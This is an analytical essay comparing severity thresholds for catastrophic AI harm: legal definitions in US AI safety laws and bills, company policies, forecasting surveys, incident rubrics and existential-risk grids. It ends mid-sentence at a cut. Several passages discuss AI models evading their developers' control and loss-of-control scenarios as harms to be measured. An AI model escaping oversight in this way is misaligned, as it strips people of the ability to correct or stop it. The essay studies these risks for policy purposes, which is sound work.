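Insurers' curves measure money and leave out deaths unless someone has assigned them a dollar value. Legislators and forecasters often want to count both deaths and financial losses without adding them together, so they call an event catastrophic if its death toll passes one threshold or its cost passes another.

Only the loss that is larger relative to its own limit matters. With limits of 50 people and $1 billion, an event counts if

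max(people harmed ÷ 50, damage ÷ $1 billion) > 1

If a threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, an accident can be scored by its deaths or its damage as a fraction of the limit, whichever is larger. An accident that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage scores 0.9 and falls below the threshold, while one that kills 51 people and damages nothing scores 1.02 and exceeds it. Yet at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the first accident is about twice as bad as the second.

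### The legal definitions

Most current American wording follows California's 2025 act, SB 53. The act covers the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 ..." or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same two figures. Its dollar threshold is "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027.

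Size alone is not enough in New York. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

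*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, repeats the thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

Anthropic has also proposed a federal law. Its June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) described catastrophic risk without numbers, as a contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage", and recommended a definition in line with California's. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's figures, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

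In California and New York, the threshold determines when developers must publish assessments and report incidents, but in Anthropic's draft it determines when the government may stop a model.

### What the companies use themselves

AI companies have set much higher thresholds than California's in their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm in nearly the same terms, but also counted grave injuries. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 times California's threshold for casualties and 200 times its threshold for damage.

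*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of highly capable AI, gives no threshold for severe harm and leaves it to society to set one. This avoids giving a company the power to decide how many deaths count as severe. But nobody can check whether an event qualifies until society has decided, and the paper doesn't specify how society should decide.

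### Implied exchange rates

Dividing a threshold's dollar figure by its number of people gives an implied exchange rate in dollars per person. The table compares the American laws with three other scales. AIRO is the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, and the Delphi study is the 2026 survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks on a five-level rubric.

| Threshold | Arithmetic | Dollars per person |
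|---|---|---|
| California, New York and the federal bills | $1 billion ÷ 50 killed or seriously injured | $20 million |
| AIRO | $220 billion ÷ 100,000 deaths | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study | $100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths | $100,000 |
| Caldera and Wirasinghe's parallel bands | Damage band ÷ matching human band | About $1,000 |

The highest rate, in dollars per death, is 20,000 times the lowest. The ratio rises to two million if we include LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, which asked about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Its rate is $2 billion per death, about 900 times the rate in AIRO, which the same institute runs. The companies' phrases are too vague to give a single rate. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars divided by "thousands" of deaths could be anything from about $22 million per death ($200 billion for 9,000 deaths) to $450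 million ($900 billion for 2,000).

We can check these rates against the value of a statistical life. The laws' $20 million is about 1.4 times the US figure of $14.2 million. AIRO's $2.2 million is low by American standards but close to an income-adjusted world average of $2.4 million. That average values a statistical life at about 165 years of output per person, with world output per person at roughly $14,600 a year. The Delphi study's $100,000 is less than seven years of that output, and $1,000 is less than a month's.

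These differences can change how disasters rank. Under an either-or rule, the 2004 tsunami in Sri Lanka ranks above the 2013 Alberta flood in severity if the exchange rate is more than about $163,000 per death (the flood's $5.7 billion ÷ the tsunami's 35,000 deaths). The tsunami therefore ranks above the flood at the rates in the laws and AIRO, and below it at the other two rates.

Caldera and Wirasinghe avoid this result because their finished scale grades disasters by deaths alone. Under their dollar bands, the $200 billion cyberattack in case A would count as much as harm to 200 million people.

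### Does a threshold put a price on a life?

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics complain the company's draft bill puts a price on human life and lets technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. On this reading, a law with a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies a value of $20 million per person.

But a law can name two separate grounds for action without treating them as equally bad. A hospital may admit anyone with a very high fever or a broken hip without its doctors thinking the two are equally serious. A threshold for intervention also doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable, as Neely (2026) points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Other laws still apply to an AI system that kills 49 people. New York's act, for example, leaves developers' duties under other laws in place.

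The drafting history is also evidence against reading the figures as the price of a life. An earlier version of California's SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Both states later halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million per person. It seems more likely that legislators wanted the laws to cover smaller disasters, and kept $1 billion because it is a convenient round number, than that both states had decided a life was worth twice as much.

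The laws also count a serious injury the same as a death. If the thresholds were read as valuations, a serious injury would be worth $20 million, more than US regulators assign to a death.

The ratio of 50 casualties to $1 billion is weak evidence of how legislators value lives. If they had set each figure at the smallest loss they thought justified the legal duty, they would consider the two losses equally serious, at least at the threshold. But they also take into account what a court can easily establish and what the bill's opponents will accept.

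The inference is much stronger for AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute says each severity threshold can be reached through deaths or "equivalent morbidity or economic damages", where morbidity means illness and injury. The models give one probability for the whole threshold, so readers cannot tell whether a forecast is mostly about deaths or money. Rubrics have the same problem, because an expert's top rating affects the average score in the same way whether the expert was thinking of a million deaths or $100 billion.

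A forecasting question that accepts either deaths or dollars can treat the two losses as equal even if its author doesn't think they are. Fifty deaths is a far lower bar than $100 billion of damage, so most of the 62% chance that LEAP's experts gave for 2050 probably reflects expected deaths.

### One low threshold and seven test cases

This table applies three of the thresholds to the test cases, looking only at size.

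| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | 1 million deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes |
| B. Epidemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. War | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E. Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | No | No | No |
| G. Lasting misery | If it includes serious injury | If it counts as morbidity | No |

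The low legal threshold puts cases A to E in one class, even though the cyberattack exceeds it 200 times over in cost and extinction exceeds it 164 million times over in deaths. Case A also shows how much the money figure matters. With 300 deaths and $200 billion in losses, it narrowly misses AIRO's threshold but meets the Delphi study's, where the death figure is ten times as high but the money figure is less than half as high.

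New York's other conditions separate the cases by factors unrelated to severity. The cyberattack counts if an AI system carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but may not count if criminals direct the system at every step. The epidemic counts if a model gave expert help in making the pathogen, unless the same information was already public in a similar form. If generals used AI only to plan the war in case C, it would be hard to fit under any of the conditions, and the act excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

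Requiring a single incident also excludes harm that builds up gradually. A thousand separate AI accidents with ten deaths each would not reach New York's threshold. AIRO forecasts cumulative harm from AI incidents, so all 10,000 deaths would count towards its threshold of 100,000.

Case F may never meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, because nobody dies and people grow richer. Evading human control is one of New York's conditions, but it counts only if it could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

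Incident reporting rules could catch case F earlier. New York requires developers to report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, that bill would require them to report any loss of control, even one that harmed nobody. The government would then hear about an escaped model, although its power to act would still depend on large harms. Neither rule would help if people spent several decades willingly handing over their influence, since there might be no incident to report.

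The European Union defines the danger more broadly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU also considers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Some of these could occur in case F. These harms are harder to measure than deaths or dollars, so developers and regulators have more room to disagree about whether a harm is large enough to count.

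### The case for a low threshold

CSIS calls the American thresholds high, and they do exceed most of the harm that AI has caused so far. Forecasters use a far higher threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, which is 16 million times as many people.

The main argument for a low threshold is that a law has to take effect before the worst happens. A model that could help kill a million people could almost certainly help kill 51, so a threshold of 50 also covers the larger danger. If the threshold were a million deaths, developers could argue that their model's danger fell short of it, and regulators would have no past event for comparison. New York's legislature similarly justifies its reporting rules by the government's need for prompt information about emerging risks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

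A fixed number is also easier to enforce. Neely argues that a test a court can apply is far more useful than voluntary principles. Judges would still have to decide what is foreseeable and what counts as a serious injury, but not how much harm makes an event a catastrophe.

This argument works best when the duties are light. Under New York's act, a large developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. Those requirements seem reasonable for guarding against 51 deaths. Blocking a model that millions of people use is a much bigger step, so one might expect a higher threshold for it.

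Anthropic's draft keeps the low figures but restricts the government's power to block a model by requiring that the risk be imminent and that the Commerce Department persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Under the imminence test, the government could act on a threat to 51 people next week, but perhaps not on a threat of extinction in ten years. Anthropic's June framework was less restrictive, since one of its options would let an agency seek remedies for any "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

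Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

A regulator cannot use a low threshold to decide which of two qualifying dangers deserves more attention. In New York, the people who apply the law make that judgment. Officials may consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report to other agencies, but the act contains no scale for measuring severity. Each developer may set its own tiers of thresholds for its models' capabilities.

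## Five-level rubrics that combine many kinds of harm

A rubric has more levels and covers more kinds of harm than a legal threshold, which sorts outcomes into two classes and usually covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses. The rubric is a table with a row for each level of severity and a column for each kind of harm. Each cell contains an anchor, a short description of that kind of harm at that level. A rater grades an event by finding the anchor that fits in each column. For example, if a chatbot leaks the identities of 500 people and costs nobody any money, a rater might give the leak level 2 for privacy and level 1 for financial loss.

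### From a list of harms to a severity scale

The most widely used AI rubrics grew out of a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and damage to democratic norms. It leaves severity levels to later work. After annotating about 100 incidents, the CSET team found that people disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could differ over whether that harmed anyone.

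Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that grades reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, on ten kinds of harm. A language model first lists the harms in each incident. It then grades the incident from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The scale originally ran from 0 to 10, but AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) replaced it with five levels.

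The tool is now part of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the tracker's *How is AI harming us?* The current rubric, set out in the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 kinds of harm. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

When Mylius spot-checked the early version, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now reports that its model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Experts often disagree about intangible harms, so this is a modest standard for those harms.

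MIT AI Incident Tracker's *June 2026 Update* (2026) describes two measures of agreement between raters. One is the share of incidents on which two raters choose the same level. This share can be high because most incidents do negligible harm of most kinds. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents in the tracker have level 1 for direct financial harm. Two raters who each gave that level to a random 78% of incidents would agree on at least 61% of all incidents. The other measure, quadratic weighted kappa, corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3, which assumes that the levels are equally far apart.

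The tracker grades incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. A single entry can also cover many cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 12 entries in the database about conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Together, those entries described an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 such conversations.

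### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adapted the ten-column rubric for forecasting. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030, and experts rated only those they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

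For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures. According to the study's online dashboard, by MIT FutureTech, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, all 24 remained above 5%, and five remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

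These figures are much higher than the 0.01–0.35% by 2030 that the Delphi study cites from forecasting tournaments, but the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Its question also doesn't specify whether the harm must come from a single disaster. One expert doubted that mitigations could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. The Delphi study also acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

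### What the top level merges

The table gives the anchors for three of the study's ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
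| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

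Level 5 for physical harm covers death tolls across nearly four powers of ten, a range that Caldera and Wirasinghe's scale divides into four levels. The same row includes "authoritarian lock-in", in which an authoritarian system becomes permanent.

The Delphi study warns that anchors at the same level may not be equally bad. Lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A similar doubt applies to level 2, which groups election interference with nonfatal injuries and losses under $1 million, although a stolen national election seems far worse than either.

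The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion. The researchers raised this to $100 billion after testing the rubric with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That reason is questionable, because a loss does not become less severe when it becomes common. The change also left no level for a $50 billion loss. The threshold for deaths stayed the same, so the new dollar figure raised the implied value of a death tenfold, to $100,000.

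Mylius avoided this problem by not claiming that the same level is equally severe across different kinds of harm. The Delphi study could not, because its instruction to use the highest level makes sense only if levels are comparable across columns.

### Averaging the levels

The Delphi study ranks risks by their mean severity, which is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. The table shows the five highest-ranked risks under business as usual. "Competitive dynamics" refers to AI developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. The last column shows what the mean would be if the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5.

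| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Mean if level 5 counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4.57 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 4.54 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 4.32 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4.37 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 4.08 |

A mean of 3.49 combines severity with probability, so it does not show how bad the harm would be if it happened. The same mean could come from a risk that is certain to cause substantial or severe harm, or from one with a 62% chance of catastrophe and a 38% chance of negligible harm.

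Like any average of ordinal levels, the mean also treats every step as equal. In the physical-harm column, the minimum death toll rises about a hundredfold from level 3 to level 4 and about ten-thousandfold from level 4 to level 5. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5, power centralisation moves above competitive dynamics in the ranking by mean.

In any case, the survey can't show which of those two risks is more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The 95% confidence intervals for their chances of doing so are 12.1–24.8% and 12.0–21.6%. A larger survey could narrow the intervals, but it could not show how far apart the rubric's levels are.

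The chance of catastrophic harm is a better figure to report because it stays the same however we number the levels. We can also calculate the chance of harm at or above each level, as insurers do for losses. If these chances are higher for one risk than for another at every level, the first risk is worse under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If they are higher at some levels and lower at others, we can't tell from the order of the levels alone which risk is worse.

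### Measures based on order or spread

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose an index meant to use only the order of severity levels. They argue that people may agree that financial loss is worse than inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm without agreeing on the size of the gaps. Their index, AIH, is the area under a graph of severity rank against the cumulative share of incidents. It simplifies to

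AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of levels

AIH puts kinds of harm in the same order as their incidents' average rank would. On a five-level scale, a kind of harm scores 0.5 if all its incidents are at level 3, or if half are at level 1 and half at level 5. Renumbering the top level no longer changes the result, but the index still treats the steps between ranks as equal.

Splitting a level can also change the ranking. Suppose all incidents of one kind of harm are at level 4, while another kind has half at level 2 and half at level 5. The first kind scores 0.70 and the second 0.60. If we split level 5 into three levels and the second kind's worst incidents belong in the highest, the scores become 0.50 and 0.57, so the second kind now ranks as worse.

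In their main demonstration, Vei and colleagues rank the groups harmed by AI rather than the harms themselves, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harm gets the highest score, 0.85. Small changes to the order of the groups barely affect the results, but allowing any order can lower this score to 0.13.

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread across levels. They adapt the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally people share income. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. Here the five severity levels take the place of people, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income. The tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, so each level has three counts. One of their main indices is

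concentration = average distance between two levels' counts ÷ (2 × 3)

The distance combines the differences in all three counts, each divided by the average count. It is averaged over every ordered pair of levels, including each level paired with itself. The index is 0 if incidents are spread evenly over the five levels and 0.462 if all incidents share a single level that is the same on all three ratings.

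Environmental harm has the highest concentration, 0.461, because almost every incident did negligible environmental damage. Only one scored above negligible for direct damage, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity*. The index would be just as high if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe. Malicious content has the highest AIH score for direct harm but the lowest concentration.

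Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity, but suggest it may help identify harms that deserve closer attention. That seems doubtful, because the index does not depend on which levels are worse.

### The test cases and the case for rubrics

| Case | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 5 | Losses exceed $100 billion, though 300 deaths alone would be level 4 |
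| B. Epidemic | 5 | More than a million deaths |
| C. War | 5 | More than a million deaths |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 5 | More than a million deaths |
| E. Extinction | 5 | More than a million deaths |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | Probably 5 | Closest to global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| G. Lasting misery | 2 to 5 | Depends on the cause |

Rubrics handle case F better than death tolls or dollar totals because they can give a high rating to a catastrophe that kills nobody and leaves people rich. The rating for case G is less certain because the Delphi rubric has no column for psychological harm. Misery under total surveillance would be level 5, but misery from painful illness might be only level 2. The rubric puts the cyberattack and extinction at the same level, though dividing the top level by death toll would separate them.

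The main defence of the scale is that Mylius designed it to sort incidents that have already happened. No recorded AI incident has killed a million people, so merging all larger death tolls loses no information about past incidents. The lower levels also distinguish harms that would score the same on a death count, such as a minor privacy breach and nationwide surveillance.

This defence is much weaker for forecasts, because the outcomes that matter most are all in the top level. The Delphi researchers chose five levels to keep the survey manageable, and decided that adding a level to close the gap in financial losses was not worth the extra effort. But separate levels for a million deaths, 100 million deaths and extinction would make the answers far more informative. Matching anchors for intangible harms would be harder to write. The Delphi study suggests a separate survey in which experts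 would try to agree on a common scale.

Another defence is that governments already have to compare unlike harms when they decide how to spend money. Written anchors let others see and challenge those comparisons, as the study's warning about lock-in shows. A rubric is less helpful for harms that have no column. Overreliance on AI, which can include emotional dependence, ranked 20th by severity in the Delphi study but 8th when experts named the risks that most concerned them. The lack of a column for psychological harm may partly explain the difference, although people outside each specialty also answered the question about which risks most concerned them.

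The rubric also had no column for harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column, which they found difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned that its low ratings did not mean experts thought it unimportant.

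## Grids of scope, severity and persistence

A grid grades each outcome on two scales, usually how many people it affects and how badly, whereas the Delphi study's rubric gives each outcome a single level.

If everyone alive lost one day of life, the total loss would be about 22.5 million life-years, the same as in a massacre of 450,000 people who each had 50 years left to live. A count of life-years gives these two outcomes the same score, while a grid puts the lost day under "worldwide but barely noticeable" and the massacre under "local but fatal".

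### From six cells to fifteen

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. His grid uses only scope and intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | **X** (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
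| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or permanently ruins their chance of living the sort of life they want. A life sentence, for example, counts as a terminal harm to one person.

Bostrom's "endurable" category includes severe catastrophes, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. Either could still be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

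In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom enlarged the grid to 15 cells.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | **X** (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
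| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A trans-generational harm affects many generations, and a pan-generational one affects all or almost all future generations. "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. (The 2013 paper calls intensity "severity".)

The new rows changed what the columns measure. A brief global tyranny counted as endurable in the 2002 grid because humanity would outlast it. In the 2013 grid it counts as crushing because it ruins the lives of the people under it, and the scope axis now covers its short duration.

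Existential risk is in the top right corner of both grids. Bostrom considers it far worse than anything else in the grid, mainly because of the number of future lives at stake. The same cell contains extinction, permanent stagnation and an irreparably flawed future, which he calls comparably serious. He adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, since some theories of value treat certain kinds of extinction as fairly benign. The cell therefore marks a type of outcome that is usually, but not always, extremely bad.

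### Comparing cells on different rows

Under Bostrom's rule, equally probable risks become more serious towards the upper right of the grid. This puts genocide above a recession and below extinction. But it doesn't rank genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, because genocide is more intense but ozone loss has a wider scope. The rule leaves 3 of the 15 pairs of cells unranked in the 2002 grid, and 30 of 105 in the 2013 grid.

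Some of the unranked pairs are easy to judge. Almost everyone would say that a genocide is worse than the loss of a Picasso, although the painting is lost to every future generation, and that a dark age is worse than one fatal car crash, although the crash is more intense. The more intense harm is worse in the first pair and the wider harm in the second, so we can't rank all the cells by giving one axis priority.

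Multiplying the number of people affected by the average loss to each combines scope and severity into one number, but it gives the lost day and the massacre the same score again. Bostrom's simplifying assumptions allow this calculation, since he supposes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. Anyone who thinks the massacre is worse has to reject simple addition and decide how much extra weight intense harms deserve, because the grid doesn't set that weight.

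The labels are also too broad for the calculation. "Local" covers both a village and a country of a billion people, so two harms in the same cell can differ in scope by a factor of a million.

### Objections to the rows and columns

In *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), the philosopher Torres mainly criticises an intermediate version of the grid, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. That version's rows are personal, local, global and transgenerational, and its columns are imperceptible, endurable and terminal.

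Torres objects that "imperceptible" is a kind of "endurable", since anyone can endure a harm they barely notice. That is true of the words' ordinary meanings, but the objection is weak against the 2013 definitions, in which an endurable harm has to be significant. An ordinal scale can have two levels for milder outcomes as long as they don't overlap.

The more serious objection is to the rows, where personal, local and global describe how far a harm spreads, while transgenerational also describes how long it lasts. The grid therefore has no place for a harm that affects few people at a time but continues indefinitely. Torres's example is a survivable genetic mutation that parents pass on to their descendants. An AI example would be the people of one small country permanently losing control of their government to machines.

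Ageing is hard to place for a related reason. It kills everyone, but humanity continues because people have children. Torres notes that the 2008 grid had a question mark beside ageing, and suspects that Bostrom added the transgenerational row to distinguish the death of every individual from the extinction of the species.

Torres also finds the definition of existential risk redundant, because "transgenerational" already means global and permanent, yet the definition of "terminal" includes permanence again. Terminal outcomes also include a permanent fall in quality of life, which people can survive, so "terminal" and "endurable" aren't true alternatives.

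The proposed replacement has three axes: spatial scope (personal, local or global), temporal scope (generational or transgenerational) and intensity (endurable or terminal). "Terminal" now has its dictionary meaning, so a terminal outcome for humanity is extinction. The 6-to-10-year volcanic winter after the Toba super-eruption is global, generational and endurable. The disappearance of the Maldives under rising seas would be a local harm.

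The table places the seven test cases in the three systems, assuming that the cyberattack in case A hits one country.

| Case | 2002 grid | 2013 grid | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | Local, endurable | Local, endurable for most | Local, generational, endurable |
| B. Epidemic | Global, endurable | Global, endurable for most | Global, generational, endurable |
| C. War | Global, endurable | Global, endurable for most | Global, generational, endurable |
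| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | Global, endurable | Global or trans-generational, crushing | Global, generational, endurable |
| E. Extinction | Existential | Existential | Global, transgenerational, terminal |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | Existential | Pan-generational, intensity unclear | Global, transgenerational, endurable |
| G. Lasting misery | Existential | Existential | Global, transgenerational, endurable |

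The 2002 grid puts a disaster that kills 99% of humanity in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer, because humanity recovers from both. The 2013 grid separates them, but it has no rule for combining groups that the same disaster affects unequally. The war in case C, for example, is crushing for the 820 million people it kills and may be endurable for the other 90%.

Case F shows that the 2013 grid doesn't fully match the definition of existential catastrophe that goes with it. A permanent loss of all influence could meet the definition, but the grid's "crushing" column refers to death or a lower quality of life, and the people in case F are rich. On quality of life alone, case F might belong in the "endurable" column, along with the destruction of cultural heritage.

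Torres's version separates extinction from F and G, but it puts F and G in the same cell as any mild harm that lasts forever. Torres accepts that only the worst outcomes in this cell would count as existential. Picking them out takes a finer scale of intensity, which the three axes don't provide. (In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a possible "hellish" column for states worse than death.)

### One colour for probability and severity

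None of these grids includes probability. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, instead grade risks mainly by the probability that they cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They based their scale on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids.

| Colour | Probability of extinction | Response | Example |
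|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis like the Cuban missile crisis |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | Failure to control AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public programmes | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
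| White | Under 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Smaller disasters get a colour too, because they might lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They put the chance of nuclear war leading to collapse this century at roughly 10%, which multiplied by the second figure gives 1%, or orange. They give a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity a 10% chance this century. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of extinction gives 0.1%, on the border between orange and yellow, and they class it as yellow.

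A reader can't recover a risk's probability and severity from its colour alone. Turchin and Denkenberger give self-replicating nanotechnology a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. They also estimate a 1% chance *each year* of a 10% shortfall in world food production, which could kill a tenth of humanity. At that rate, the chance of at least one such shortfall in a century is about 63%. Both risks are orange, even though the food shortfall is far more likely and most people would survive it.

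The colour of an outcome can also change while its severity stays the same. Asteroid impact is green, but it would turn purple if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth. The Sun's growth into a red giant is practically certain and would destroy all life on Earth, but it is white because it is so far in the future. None of the seven test cases has a colour, because each is an outcome without a probability. Extinction could have any of the six colours.

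Combining probability and severity suits the scale's purpose, which is to show the public and policymakers how much effort a danger deserves. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that governments would respond similarly to a threat of a billion deaths and a threat of extinction. The colour doesn't show probability and severity separately, but they also publish a matrix with the size of the catastrophe on one axis and its probability on the other. In the matrix, AI with the wrong goals has a 1–10% chance of destroying all life on Earth. That probability alone would make it orange, but their rules let severity raise a risk's colour, and they class AI as red. Red can therefore mean a 50% chance of human extinction or a 5% chance that all life on Earth is destroyed.

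The matrix has no column for cases F and G. Turchin and Denkenberger chose extinction as their reference point because they consider lost potential and suffering too arbitrary to measure.

### A grid for loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, drew a grid for AI loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. One axis is severity, which combines how many people are affected and how badly. The other is persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt.

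They looked for scenarios in 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in detail how an outcome would come about and that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios. They then dropped every scenario whose economic cost they couldn't estimate, which left 12.

Stix and colleagues convert each cost to a score with a logarithmic formula:

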